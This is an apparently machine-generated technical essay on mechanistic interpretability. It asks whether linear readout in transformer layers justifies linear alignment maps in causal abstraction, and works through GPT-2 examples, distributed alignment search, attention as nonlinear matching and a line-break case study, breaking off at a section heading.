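# Do Later Transformer Layers Read Only Linearly? Linear Readout as a Reason for Linear Alignment Maps

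## How transformer layers read activations, and what an alignment map does

Mechanistic interpretability research tries to work out which computations a trained neural network carries out. One of its formal tools, causal abstraction, tests whether a network implements a given algorithm. The researcher pairs each variable of the algorithm with some part of the network's activations (the numbers the network computes on its way from input to output), changes both in corresponding ways, and checks whether the outputs still agree. The alignment map is the function that does the pairing.

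In most published work the alignment map is linear, which means it is a matrix. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder et al., 2025) points out that the definition of causal abstraction does not require this. One argument for linear maps is based on the transformer, the architecture behind current language models. Every layer of a transformer starts by multiplying its input by a matrix, so, the argument goes, a later layer can use only what a matrix can extract. Evaluating this argument requires knowing which matrices these are and what an alignment map does to the vectors they multiply.

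### The residual stream and the matrices that read it

A transformer language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one vector for each token position. The vector begins as an embedding, a learned list of numbers for that token. Each layer then computes an update from this vector and adds it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total of the embedding and all layer outputs so far the residual stream. Layers never overwrite it, so a layer can cancel what an earlier layer added only by adding its negative.

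GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model that interpretability researchers often study, is a useful example. Hugging Face's *GPT-2* documentation lists a residual stream of 768 dimensions, 12 blocks, 12 attention heads per block and a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens. Each block has an attention layer followed by an MLP layer, a small two-layer network applied to each position separately. *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (2026) gives the MLP width as 3,072 neurons.

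Three kinds of component, called readers here, take the residual stream as input. An attention head moves information from one position to another. At the position receiving information, the head multiplies the residual stream x by its query matrix to get a query, q = W_Q x. At that position and every earlier one, it computes a key, k = W_K x, and a value, v = W_V x. It takes the dot product of the query with each key, divides by the square root of 64, and applies a softmax to turn the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output is the weighted sum of the values, multiplied by an output matrix that maps it back to 768 dimensions.

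An MLP layer multiplies x by its input weights, adds a constant to each of the 3,072 results, and applies the GELU function, a smooth curve that leaves large positive numbers nearly unchanged and pushes negative ones towards zero. A second matrix writes the result back to the stream. At the end, the unembedding matrix turns the last residual stream vector into one score per vocabulary token, which determines the prediction. GPT-2 reuses its embedding matrix as the unembedding matrix. Dar, Geva and colleagues (2022) note in *Analyzing Transformers in Embedding Space* that this last step is purely linear in GPT models, whereas BERT and T5 have a nonlinear step before the final matrix.

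The first matrix a reader applies is its input projection. In GPT-2 small the input projections are:

| Reader | Input projection | Rows × columns | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention head | query weights, W_Q | 64 × 768 | what the head looks for |
| Attention head | key weights, W_K | 64 × 768 | what each position offers for matching |
| Attention head | value weights, W_V | 64 × 768 | what the head copies |
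| MLP layer | input weights, W_in | 3,072 × 768 | one number per neuron |
| Unembedding | W_U | 50,257 × 768 | one score per vocabulary token |

The shapes matter. A matrix with 64 rows and 768 columns must map at least 704 dimensions' worth of directions to zero. Those directions form its null space, and a change to the residual stream that lies inside the null space makes no difference to what comes out of the matrix. So a single query, key or value matrix passes on a thin slice of the vector. The MLP's input weights have four times as many rows as columns, so their null space can be empty apart from the zero vector, and then every change to the residual stream shows up in at least one neuron's input. (The same goes for the unembedding, and for the twelve value matrices of one attention layer taken together, which have 768 rows between them.)

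Layer normalisation complicates these reads by centring and rescaling the vector before each one. Elhage and colleagues treat it as part of the input projection, up to a scaling factor.

They also conclude that if you rotated the residual stream and adjusted every matrix that reads from it or writes to it to compensate, the model would behave exactly as before, because the reading and writing are linear. The 768 coordinates are therefore not special. There is no reason to expect a meaningful variable to lie along a single coordinate, so a search for variables has to look along other directions too.

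### Swapping one variable

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, have an example small enough to do by hand. The task is the logical "and" of two bits, p and q. An algorithm for it could store p in an intermediate variable V and then output "V and q". (Their version has a second variable for q, which adds nothing here.) The network has two hidden neurons:

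h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q

h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q

It outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is positive. That happens only when both bits are 1, where the result is 0.08.

An interchange intervention tests whether the network implements the algorithm, using two inputs, a base and a source. The researcher runs the algorithm on the base, replaces V with the value it has on the source, and finishes the run. With base (p = 0, q = 1) and source (1, 1), the intervention changes V from 0 to 1, and the algorithm now outputs "1 and 1", which is true.

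Suppose the researcher guesses that neuron h₁ in the network represents V. On the source h₁ is 0.60, and on the base h₂ is 0.94. Combining the source's h₁ with the base's h₂ gives 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, so the network outputs false and the guess fails.

But the network does implement the algorithm, in coordinates rotated from the neurons. The two neurons are the two input bits rotated by 20 degrees, and rotating them back gives the coordinates y₁ = p and y₂ = q. Swapping y₁ instead of h₁ and then rotating forward again gives the hidden vector (0.60, 1.28), which produces 0.08 and the answer true.

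Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of such interventions after which the network's output matches the algorithm's prediction. The toy case has sixteen pairs of base and source. By direct calculation, the rotated swap gets all sixteen right, an IIA of 100%. The swap of h₁ gets fifteen right, or 94%, failing only on the pair worked through above. A wrong alignment can therefore score very well when the test includes easy pairs.

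In general an alignment map φ is an invertible function on the activation vector. It has to be invertible because the researcher changes some of the new coordinates and then needs an ordinary activation vector back, so that the rest of the network can run. For a linear alignment map, φ(h) = Rh, where R is usually an orthogonal matrix: a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. If the variable gets the first k of the new coordinates, the intervention can be written without reference to coordinates at all:

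h_new = h_base + P(h_source − h_base)

Here P is the projection onto the k-dimensional subspace that R assigns to the variable. The part of the vector inside that subspace comes from the source run, and the part perpendicular to it stays as it was in the base run.

### Learning the rotation

In a real network, nobody knows the angle in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), introduced by Geiger and colleagues, finds it by gradient descent. The researcher chooses a layer and a number of dimensions k, and starts with an orthogonal matrix R. For each pair of inputs, the procedure rotates the base and source activations, swaps the k coordinates, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the network's output with the algorithm's output after the same swap, and adjusts R to reduce the mismatch while keeping the network's weights frozen.

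They tested DAS on a three-layer network trained to decide whether two pairs of objects have the same relation, meaning the objects are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The hypothesis was that the network first computes whether each pair is equal and then compares the two results. At the first hidden layer, DAS found an alignment with an IIA of 1.00, compared with at most 0.60 for a search over groups of whole neurons and 0.50 for guessing. These scores are the best of three runs, measured on the same pairs used to train the rotation. In their later experiments, Sutter and colleagues score the map on pairs not used to train it, which is safer when a map has many parameters.

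Geiger and colleagues define the intervention for any invertible function. In practice they used only rotations, remarking that nonlinear maps would also be well defined but harder to implement efficiently. Ease of implementation doesn't show that a linear map is the right choice. Most arguments that it is start from a claim about how networks store information.

### Represented, accessible, encoded

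Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, separate two claims that "linear" can refer to here. They define a feature as any number that depends on the input text, such as 1 if the text is about cats and 0 if not. The list of feature values is z, and the activation vector is x.

Features are linearly represented if the activation x equals Az, where z is the vector of feature values and A is a fixed matrix. Each column of A is one feature's direction, so x is the sum of these directions, each scaled by its feature's value.

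A feature is linearly accessible if there is a fixed vector b, called a probe vector, whose dot product with the activation x equals the feature's value up to a small error for every input under consideration. Each row of a layer's input projection computes a dot product of this kind, so linear accessibility bears on which features the layer can read.

The vector that reads a feature from an activation can differ from the direction that represents it. Garg and colleagues show this with the features "cat" and "happy", which we can illustrate with simple numbers. Let "cat" have the direction (1, 0) and "happy" the direction (1, 1), which are 45 degrees apart. A text with cat value c and happy value h has the activation (c + h, h). The dot product with cat's own direction gives c + h, so a happy text can be mistaken for one about cats. The probe vector (1, −1) gives (c + h) − h = c, and (0,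 1) recovers h. This works because each probe vector is orthogonal to the *other* feature's direction, and the feature directions need not be orthogonal to each other.

Here both properties hold, but with different vectors. A feature can also be linearly represented without being linearly readable. Suppose three features in two dimensions have directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and at most one is present at a time. The features are linearly represented by construction, and the four possible activations are all different, so the activation determines which feature, if any, is present. But a linear probe for the third feature would have to give about 0 on (1, 0), about 0 on (0, 1) and about 1 on their sum, and any probe vector is off by at least one third on at least one of the three. Storing more features than there are dimensions, in directions that cannot all be orthogonal, is called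 superposition. Linear reading limits superposition more tightly than nonlinear reading does.

A linear probe can also recover a variable z perfectly when the activation is not z times a fixed direction. For example, the probe (1, 0) recovers z from the activation (z, z²).

A variable is nonlinearly encoded if the activation vector determines it but no probe vector recovers it. The third feature above barely qualifies, since a single neuron with a threshold between 1 and 2 on the sum of the two coordinates would detect it. The standard hard case is the exclusive-or of two bits p and q, which is 1 when the bits differ and 0 when they agree. If the activation is (p, q), it determines the exclusive-or. But any linear score b·x, with or without an added constant, has the same total over (0, 0) and (1, 1) as over (0, 1) and (1, 0), because the two pairs of points have the same sum. To match the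 exclusive-or, these totals would have to be 0 and 2, so every linear score is off by at least a half on some input. Adding a threshold does not help, because if both agreeing points scored below it and both differing points scored above it, the totals could not be equal.

A linear alignment map thus has no coordinate for the exclusive-or of these two bits, but a nonlinear map can have one. For example, let s = p + q and map (p, q) to (s, p − q + 10s(2 − s)). This map is invertible because s determines the term 10s(2 − s), which can be subtracted to recover p − q. The second coordinate is 0 when the bits agree and 9 or 11 when they differ.

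That flexibility is also why researchers want to restrict the map. Sutter and colleagues prove, under fairly weak assumptions, that an unrestricted map can match almost any network to almost any algorithm. A perfect IIA would then give no information about the particular network being studied, so researchers have usually allowed only linear maps.

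## The argument that later layers can use only linearly readable information

The danger of trivial matches is a reason to restrict alignment maps somehow, but it doesn't single out linearity. The reason for choosing linearity in particular comes from the architecture. In its simplest form the argument has four steps:

1. Every reader begins by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix.
2. A matrix passes on only linear functions of its input: each number it puts out is the dot product of one row with the input vector.
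3. So a later layer can use a variable only if the variable is linearly accessible.
4. So alignment maps should be linear, since a nonlinear map may single out variables that no later layer can use.

Steps 1 and 2 are correct if we ignore the normalisation before each read. Step 3 does not follow from them, although some weaker, similar-sounding claims do. Step 4 would not follow even if step 3 were true.

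### "In a single step"

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) give the core of step 3 in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The paper is mostly about superposition in small networks, but it opens with reasons to expect linear representations. One is that a neuron matching a template fires more strongly the better the match, so its output is naturally a feature value times a direction. Another, statistical reason is that what a network learns about a direction can carry over to inputs unlike those it trained on. The reason that matters here is that a neuron in the next layer can use its input weights to select a linearly represented feature, which then consistently excites or inhibits it. If the representation were nonlinear, they write, "the model would not be able to do this in a single step".

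Elhage and colleagues make a weaker claim than step 3. They grant that a network with several layers can build nonlinear representations and get the information back out, but their intuition is that doing so is generally inefficient.

They give a small example in which a network has to squeeze two numbers x and y, each between 0 and 1, into a single number t. It could divide the range of t into three equal segments, with x determining the segment and y the position within it. If x = 0.5 and y = 0.6, x falls in the middle third, so t = (1 + 0.6)/3, or about 0.53. A decoder that multiplies t by 3 gets 1.6. The part after the decimal point, 0.6, is exactly y, and the 1 means that x lies between one third and two thirds.

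If x and y are uniformly distributed, the best linear estimate of y from t accounts for only a ninth of y's variance (by direct calculation), even though t determines y completely. The scheme also stores more than a linear one could, since keeping only x, or only the average of x and y, leaves nine times as much expected squared error. A real network can't compute the sudden jumps between segments and has to approximate them with steep slopes, but Elhage and colleagues find that the nonlinear scheme still does better with slopes as wide as 0.1.

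They still doubt that large models do much of this. Packing and unpacking would take about 12 neurons per segment, or 36 for the example above. Most of a model's computation is linear, so it would have to unpack the numbers before doing anything natural with them. Gradient descent may also struggle to learn matching packing and unpacking steps. These are sensible reasons to expect nonlinear codes to be rare, but they concern how much computation the codes need and how easily they can be learned. The paper's account of how that computation scales in large models is a guess.

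A result from Garg and colleagues counts against this argument, because it implies that a network could gain a lot by decoding nonlinearly. Suppose at most k of m features are active at once. If the decoder can be any algorithm, the number of dimensions needed to store the features grows roughly as k log(m/k). A linear decoder needs almost k times as many, on the order of (k²/log k) log(m/k). However, the standard nonlinear algorithm solves an optimisation problem, searching for the feature values with the smallest total size that would produce the activation, and a neuron can't do this. Garg and colleagues also prove that adding a constant and an activation function to a linear probe hardly increases the number of features that can be decoded, so a single neuron is more or less at the linear limit.

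### Linear readout before transformers

Neuroscientists had a version of this idea fifteen years earlier. In *Untangling invariant object recognition*, DiCarlo and Cox (2007) explain why recognising objects is hard. A glimpse of a face produces a pattern of activity across the million or so cells that carry signals out of the retina. This pattern can be treated as a point in a space with one dimension per cell. As the face turns or moves, the point travels over a curved surface. The surfaces for two different faces do not touch, so the retina's activity contains the information needed to tell the faces apart. But the surfaces fold around each other like crumpled sheets of paper, so no flat boundary separates them and a linear readout cannot reliably distinguish the faces.

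DiCarlo and Cox argue that successive areas of visual cortex re-represent the image until a flat boundary can separate different objects. Simple linear classifiers can identify an object's category from activity in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of this pathway. DiCarlo and Cox prefer linear classifiers as the test of a good format because a neuron could implement one in a single processing step, by adding up weighted inputs and applying a threshold.

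This is an odd precedent for step 3, because in this account the brain starts from a tangled signal and does use it, over several stages. Linear readability means that the untangling is done and one more neuron could read out the information.

Alain and Bengio (2016) brought the idea to deep networks in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, on the activations of each layer of an image classifier, without letting the probe affect the network. Their argument for linear readability applies only to the last layer. Because that layer is a linear classifier, training pushes its input towards linear separability. They describe any separability in earlier layers as a by-product.

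They also point out that no layer can add information about the input, since each computes its output from the one before. Yet in ResNet-50, a network for classifying photographs, the probe's error fell from 94% after the first residual block to 31% after the sixteenth. Some of that drop may come from the method, because they pooled each channel over the whole image before probing, which discards a lot of spatial detail in the early layers. In a smaller network for handwritten digits, the random layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2% before any training. The biggest improvement came at the first ReLU (a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero). So a matrix with random weights followed by a simple nonlinearity can expose information that a linear probe on the input misses.

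In *Decoding the Brain*, Ritchie, Kaplan and Klein (2017) make a careful philosophical criticism of this line of thought. They attack the "decoder's dictum", the principle that if researchers can decode information from neural activity, this is strong evidence that the activity represents it. As they reconstruct it, the reasoning is that neurons combine their inputs roughly linearly, so a linear classifier can stand in for the brain's own readout, and the brain can use whatever the classifier can decode. One neuroimaging paper they quote describes linearly decodable information as open to "biologically plausible readout in a single step".

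They accept that linear classifiers are biologically plausible but deny that this makes them a good stand-in for the brain's own readout. A linear classifier will exploit any difference between conditions, including ones the brain ignores. For example, a linear classifier on fMRI scans told directions of motion apart with 86% accuracy in the primary visual cortex but 65% in V5/MT+, the area specialised for motion. Decoding can also miss information that is present. In macaques, decoding from fMRI failed to find face identity in a region where single-neuron recordings show that it is strongly represented.

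Such misses should be less of a problem in transformer research, because researchers have every activation and weight, whereas an fMRI scan blurs many neurons together. But the warning about greedy classifiers still applies, because a probe with 768 adjustable weights can find a combination of coordinates that no component of the network reads. Step 3 concerns the converse, whether everything the network uses is linearly readable. Linear readability identifies the variables a network uses only if both directions of the implication hold.

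### Three claims inside step 3

Step 3 sounds plausible partly because it is easy to mix up with claims that are true. It could mean any of these:

- A change to the residual stream that every later reader's matrix sends to zero cannot affect the output.
- A single neuron can respond reliably only to a variable that a linear score picks out.
- Later layers can never use a nonlinearly encoded variable.

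The claim about changes that every matrix sends to zero is true (again setting aside normalisation, which rescales the vector according to its length). It also limits what an individual head can read. The query, key and value matrices of one head in GPT-2 small have 192 rows in total, so changes within a subspace of at least 576 of the 768 dimensions do not affect that head. But a change that does not affect one head stays in the residual stream and reaches the next MLP layer. That layer's 3,072 by 768 input matrix almost certainly sends no nonzero change to zero, though it might shrink some directions so much that they hardly matter.

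Another problem is that null spaces limit only where in the residual stream a reader can find information, while the argument needs a limit on how that information is encoded. Suppose a head's value matrix passes on just two coordinates, which hold the bits p and q, and discards everything else. The exclusive-or of p and q can still be computed from those coordinates, though not linearly.

An MLP neuron's output depends on the activation only through one number, the input to its activation function. If that function never decreases, as with ReLU, then a neuron that reliably separates two cases amounts to a linear score with a threshold, and we have seen that no such score detects the exclusive-or. GELU is a technical exception because it dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. A GELU neuron with weights 0.75 and 0.75 and constant −1.5 gives −0.17 when the bits differ and −0.10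 or 0 when they agree. I doubt that a gap of 0.07 is large enough to support a case for nonlinear codes.

 

This limit is close to what Elhage and colleagues meant by a single step. It applies to each neuron separately, but an MLP layer's output combines thousands of neurons.

Step 4 needs the remaining claim, that later layers can never use a nonlinearly encoded variable. Steps 1 and 2 don't support it, because a linear map can preserve all the information in its input, as the identity matrix does. If the MLP's input matrix sends only the zero vector to zero, then different activations always produce different neuron inputs, and one could reconstruct the activation exactly from the 3,072 neuron inputs. The neuron inputs therefore determine everything the activation determines, including nonlinearly encoded variables.

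The argument fails because the layer applies a nonlinearity to the matrix's outputs. Each output is a linear function of the activation, but what the layer computes from them need not be. For example, if p and q are bits, one ReLU neuron can receive p + q and another p + q − 1. The first neuron's output minus twice the second's is 0, 1 or 0 when zero, one or two of the bits are 1, respectively, which is the exclusive-or. Both neurons read the activation linearly, but the exclusive-or is not linearly accessible from it.

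The remaining question is how many neurons and layers a network needs to read a nonlinear code. Some nonlinear codes take two neurons to read, while others may take several layers or more neurons than one layer has. We can't infer which codes a trained network uses from the fact that each reader starts by applying a matrix to its input.

### The Invariant Subspace Necessity theorem

In *Why Linear Interpretability Works*, Saurez, Lee and Har (2026) claim to prove the stronger result that linear structure in transformers is a matter of "architectural necessity". Their central theorem, Invariant Subspace Necessity, concerns features that a network communicates through what they call linear interfaces. They list two such interfaces, the unembedding matrix and the product of an attention head's value and output matrices.

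Everything depends on the definition of a communicable feature. A feature f assigns a value to each context c, meaning a text and a position in it. It is communicable if it meets two conditions. At least two different contexts must share the same value, and the value must be recoverable through the interface by a linear read. If W is the interface matrix and h(c) the activation, the second condition requires a fixed list of weights φ such that, for every context,

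φ · W h(c) = g(f(c))

where g turns feature values into numbers. The theorem states that for any communicable feature there is one subspace, the same for all contexts, that contains the feature-relevant part of every activation. The proof goes like this:

1. Combine φ and W into one vector, w = Wᵀφ. The condition becomes w · h(c) = g(f(c)), so a single fixed vector reads the feature from the activation.
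2. Take two contexts with the same feature value. Their activations have the same dot product with w, so the difference between them is orthogonal to w.
3. Split each activation into a feature-relevant part, which has the same dot product with w as the whole activation, and a remainder orthogonal to w.
4. Define the subspace as the span of all the feature-relevant parts. It then contains them all, and no single context determines it.

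Line 1 of the proof follows directly from the definition and gives a fixed vector w whose dot product with the activation is the feature's value. The later lines add little. The split in line 3 is not unique, contrary to what Saurez and colleagues say, because one can move any vector orthogonal to w from the remainder into the feature-relevant part without breaking either condition. If the feature-relevant part has to lie along w, the subspace is the line through w, and the theorem repeats the assumption that the dot product with w gives the feature's value. If it can be the whole activation, the subspace may be the entire space, and the theorem rules out nothing.

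So the theorem assumes its conclusion, because it shows only that linearly readable features are linearly readable. The definition also has a loophole, because g could give every feature value the same number, and then φ = 0 would make every feature communicable. Presumably g is meant to give different values different numbers. In that case, the exclusive-or of two bits in the activation (p, q) is not communicable, and the theorem does not apply to it, but an MLP layer can still compute it and act on it. Step 3 follows only if networks use only communicable features, which is the point in dispute.

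The theorem is better supported at the end of the network, where only the unembedding remains. Token scores there must be linearly readable from the normalised residual stream, because the unembedding computes them linearly. Earlier in the network, an MLP layer or another head may come between the activation and the output. The list of interfaces omits the MLP input weights, and Saurez and colleagues themselves found that a small transformer with an MLP in place of its unembedding could do its task well while a linear probe on the same activations mostly failed. They also state an exception for features that work through nonlinear gating, such as query-key routing, where a head's queries and keys determine which positions it attends to. The theorem therefore covers two of the five input projections in GPT-2 small, the value weights and the unembedding.

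Their experiments on language models support the more modest conclusion that many category features have a consistent direction. They compared class names such as "France" with descriptions that never mention the name, such as "the country of the Eiffel Tower", in the output of each attention head. In Llama 3 8B, the class name was closer to descriptions of its own class than to those of other classes in 86% to 98% of heads, depending on the dataset. This is decent evidence, but it can't show that everything a network uses must be encoded as a direction, since the test can detect only directions.

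One of their results even counts somewhat against necessity. On a task with six emotions, the best single head in GPT-2 small reached 21% accuracy with the best of their methods, barely above chance. Scoring the answers by the model's own output probabilities gave 50%, so the model uses some information that their linear methods did not find. This does not prove that the code is nonlinear, because the missing information may be in the MLP layers or spread over several heads, which they did not test.

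### Reading a variable and changing it

Even if step 3 were true and every variable a network uses were linearly accessible, step 4 would not follow. An alignment map must read a variable's value from the activation and also write in a new value without disturbing the rest, but the readout argument covers only reading.

Garg and colleagues distinguish linear accessibility, which makes probes work, from linear representation, which lets researchers change a model's behaviour by pushing activations along a direction. As we saw, a feature's probe vector can differ from the direction that represents it.

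The "cat" and "happy" features from the previous section illustrate the problem. Their activation is (c + h, h), and the probe for c is (1, −1). If the base is a happy text without cats, with activation (1, 1), and the source is a cat text that isn't happy, with activation (1, 0), then swapping in the source's cat value should give the activation of a happy text about cats, (2, 1).

With an orthogonal map, the obvious choice is to swap along the probe's direction, which gives (1.5, 0.5). This sets the cat value to 1, as intended, but lowers the happy value from 1 to 0.5. Swapping along cat's own direction, (1, 0), changes nothing, because the base and source have the same first coordinate. No other one-dimensional orthogonal swap produces (2, 1) either. A non-orthogonal linear map can produce it by using c and h as the coordinates, swapping c, and converting back. Whether the error shows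 up in the IIA depends on whether anything later reads "happy". Even though both variables are linearly accessible here, the rotations that DAS searches over cannot swap one without changing the other.

Dropping orthogonality isn't always enough. For example, if the activation is (z, z²), the probe (1, 0) recovers z. Changing z from 1 to 2 moves the activation from (1, 1) to (2, 4), a step of (1, 3). Changing z from 1 to 3 moves it to (3, 9), a step of (2, 8), which points in a different direction. A one-dimensional linear swap always moves the activation along the same line, so it can't make both changes correctly. When changing z from 1 to 3, it might produce (3, 1), which no value of z gives, and a later layer that uses the second coordinate would then act as if z were still 1 or −1.

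This can be handled by a nonlinear map whose new coordinates are the first coordinate and the second minus the square of the first. The second new coordinate is then always 0, so swapping the first one moves the activation from one point on the curve to another. A linear map could also get the right answer by swapping both dimensions, but that copies over the whole activation, including anything else the network had stored there.

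## Attention: linear copying and nonlinear matching

The linear-readout claim holds for what an attention head copies from one position to another, but not for how the head selects the positions to copy from. Saurez and colleagues exclude this selection step from their theorem.

Let x_t be the residual stream at position t, where the head writes its output, and let x_s be the residual stream at a position s that it can read from. Leaving out constants, one head computes:

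score: S_ts = (W_Q x_t) · (W_K x_s) / 8

weight: a_ts = exp(S_ts) / Σ_r exp(S_tr)

output: o_t = Σ_s a_ts W_O W_V x_s

The 8 is the square root of 64, and the sums run over every position up to and including t.

### Copying with frozen weights

Elhage and colleagues (2021) propose a thought experiment in which one runs the model once, records every attention weight, and runs it again with the attention weights frozen at those values. Each head's output is then a fixed weighted sum of the vectors W_O W_V x_s, so it is linear in the activations x_s that the head reads. In a transformer without MLP layers, and ignoring normalisation, the final token scores are also linear in the input tokens.

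So the linear-readout claim holds for this path, and each head reads only a 64-dimensional subspace of what each position stores. With frozen attention weights, a head that reads two bits p and q cannot compute their exclusive-or. It can only copy the bits to another position, where a later MLP layer might combine them. Adding more heads to the layer does not help, because a sum of linear functions is linear.

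The activation x_t affects the head's output only through the attention weights, unless the head also copies from position t itself. Position t can therefore strengthen or weaken what other positions supply, but it can't change the content. Elhage and colleagues found a side effect of this in one-layer models. If a single head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

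### Comparing two positions

Freezing the weights removes the nonlinear part of the head. Multiplying out the score gives

S_ts = x_tᵀ B x_s, where B = W_QᵀW_K / 8

*Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances* (2026) describes the attention score as a bilinear form whose matrix B has a rank no higher than the head's dimension. So in GPT-2 small, the score is a sum of at most 64 products, each of one linear reading of x_t and one of x_s. The score is linear in either activation when the other is fixed, but it is not linear in both together.

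Linear tools still work on either the query or the key when the other is held fixed. For example, *Copy Suppression* (2023), a study of one head in GPT-2 small, splits the head's query into the parts that earlier components wrote and adds up their contributions to the attention score. But the query acts as the probe vector for the key positions and changes from text to text, so no single fixed probe describes what the head reads there.

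Suppose a network stores an angle θ as the two numbers (cos θ, sin θ), and a head's query and key matrices pass these on unchanged. The dot product of two such vectors is the cosine of the angle between them. A query at 40 degrees therefore scores 1 against a key at 40 degrees and 0.5 against a key at 100 degrees. If the head also multiplies the scores by 10, the scores become 10 and 5, and the attention weights are in the ratio e⁵ to 1, about 148 to 1. The head copies almost entirely from the position with the matching angle, and the same matrices work for any angle.

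A linear probe cannot detect whether two angles match, even if it reads both activations at once. If the angles can only be 0 or 180 degrees, this is the exclusive-or problem again, with 0 and 180 as the two values of a bit.

The head can nevertheless detect the match in one step. Give it a second position to attend to, with a score of 0 and a value vector of zero. If the angles match, the first position scores 10 and gets a weight of 0.99995, so the head outputs almost exactly what that position supplies. If the angles are opposite, the score is −10, the weight is 0.00005 and the output is close to zero. A linear probe on the head's output can now tell the two cases apart. (The values have to differ for this to work. If both positions supplied the same value, the output would be the same whatever the weights.)

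The matrices can also make a query match a key at a different angle. If W_Q rotates the query by 60 degrees, the query at 40 degrees matches the key at 100. Elhage and colleagues use this to explain how a head can attend to the previous token, for example. When a network encodes positions as sines and cosines, moving along the text rotates the code, so for any relative distance, a suitable rotation in the query-key product picks out the token at that distance.

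### A head as a neuron

A head can also compute a nonlinear function of the query position alone. Suppose it chooses between two positions whose keys k₁ and k₂ and outputs o₁ and o₂ are the same for every text. (The opening tokens of a fixed prompt template would do.) The softmax of two scores depends only on their difference, so the weight on the first position is

a₁ = σ(w · x_t), where w = W_Qᵀ(k₁ − k₂) / 8 and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

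and the head's output is o₂ + a₁(o₁ − o₂). The function σ is the sigmoid, a smooth step from 0 to 1. So the head works like a neuron that takes a linear score of x_t, passes it through a smooth step and writes the result along a fixed direction. A constant in the query moves the step to any threshold.

Two such heads can compute the exclusive-or of p and q when both bits are at the receiving position. Let s = p + q. One head writes σ(20(s − 0.5)), and the other writes −σ(20(s − 1.5)). Their outputs sum to very nearly 0, 1 and 0 for s = 0, 1 and 2.

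*Attention-Only Transformers and Implementing MLPs with Attention Heads* (Huben and Morris, 2023) shows that an attention head can exactly implement a neuron for one family of activation functions. In the construction, each token attends only to itself and to a constant "bias" token whose value is zero. For a neuron with input z, the token gives itself a score of 0 and the bias token a score of −z. Its weight on itself is then σ(z) and the value it copies is z, so the output is zσ(z), the SiLU activation function. A rescaled SiLU stays within about 0.02 of GELU everywhere. An MLP layer with ℓ neurons from this family equals a sum of ℓ heads, each with an internal dimension of 1.

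Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Universal Approximation with Softmax Attention* that two attention layers with no MLP can approximate any continuous function from sequences to sequences on a bounded set of inputs. Their building block is a head that approximates a clipped linear function, which rises in a straight line between a lower and an upper limit and is flat beyond them. They divide the range between the limits into p equal steps and use the softmax to select the step nearest to the correct value. The error is at most the size of one step, plus a softmax error that shrinks as the scores grow.

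We can't infer much about what GPT-2 does from either proof. Huben and Morris's construction would need 3,072 heads to replace one of GPT-2's MLP layers, while each of its attention layers has only 12. The construction also needs an unusual attention pattern, and they expect the version that encodes this pattern in the weights to train poorly. Hu and colleagues first apply a linear map that spreads the input over more columns than the text has tokens, and ordinary transformers have no such map. The proofs do show that a network without MLP layers can compute nonlinear functions of its activations.

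### Finding the end of a line

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen et al., 2025) found that a trained model, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, relies on matching to predict line breaks in text with a fixed line width. The model receives only tokens, so it has to count the characters in the current line, work out the width from earlier lines, and determine whether the next word fits. On prose wrapped at widths from 15 to 150 characters, it predicted the line breaks with high probability by the third line.

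A linear probe on the residual stream after layer 1 explains 98.5% of the variance in the character count, but the model does not store the count along a single direction. The average layer 2 activations for each count from 1 to 150 follow a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of its variance. The width of the previous line has a similar curve at the newline token that ends that line. Other researchers have found numbers on circles and helices in language models.

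Certain heads, which Gurnee and colleagues call boundary heads, compare the two curves. They trained one probe for each possible count and one for each possible width, then multiplied the count probes by a boundary head's query matrix and the width probes by its key matrix. In an archival version from 2026, they report that the best cosine similarity between a count probe and a width probe was only about 0.25 in the residual stream, where each count lined up best with the equal width. After multiplication by the head's matrices, the best similarity was close to 1, and each count lined up best with a slightly larger width. A random head in the same layer showed almost no such structure.

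This is the angle example with an offset. The head attends strongly to the previous newline when the count is a little below the width, whatever the width is. Its output is similar with 5 and with 17 characters remaining, so the model uses several boundary heads with different offsets. Their summed outputs separate all the distances that matter.

Gurnee and colleagues also explain why a single direction each for the count and the width would not be enough. The score would then essentially be the product of two numbers, which keeps rising with the count instead of peaking when the line is nearly full. With more dimensions, the head can rotate the curve for one quantity until it lines up with the curve for the other.

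The counts come largely from attention. In layer 0, each important head attends to the previous newline for the first few tokens of a line, then gradually spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its estimate of the count is roughly flat, then rises, then flattens again, much like the clipped functions in Hu and colleagues' proof. Each head's output lies almost on a straight line, and the curve appears only in the sum of the heads' outputs.

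They checked this account by editing activations:

- Setting the count subspace to zero in an early layer had a large effect on the model's loss only when the next token was a newline.
- In a prompt about aluminium whose last line had 42 characters, they swapped in the average activation for other counts, at three early layers and the last two tokens. Editing only the six-dimensional subspace was enough to change whether the model broke the line.
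- The same two kinds of edit worked on the two-dimensional subspace that holds the number of characters remaining.
- Inserting the string "@@", which marks line positions in records of code changes, drew some counting heads away from the newline and disrupted the prediction. Of 180 two-character strings they tried, only a few had a large effect.

I find this convincing about where the model stores the count and the distance to the boundary. The evidence for the rotation is less direct because it comes from multiplying probes by the heads' weights. However, the boundary heads' attention does peak at different distances from the end of the line, as expected from the rotation. The evidence also covers only one behaviour in one model. *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs*, a follow-up on openly available models, reports that model size alone does not determine how well a model handles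 newlines.

### What a linear map can swap at the head's input

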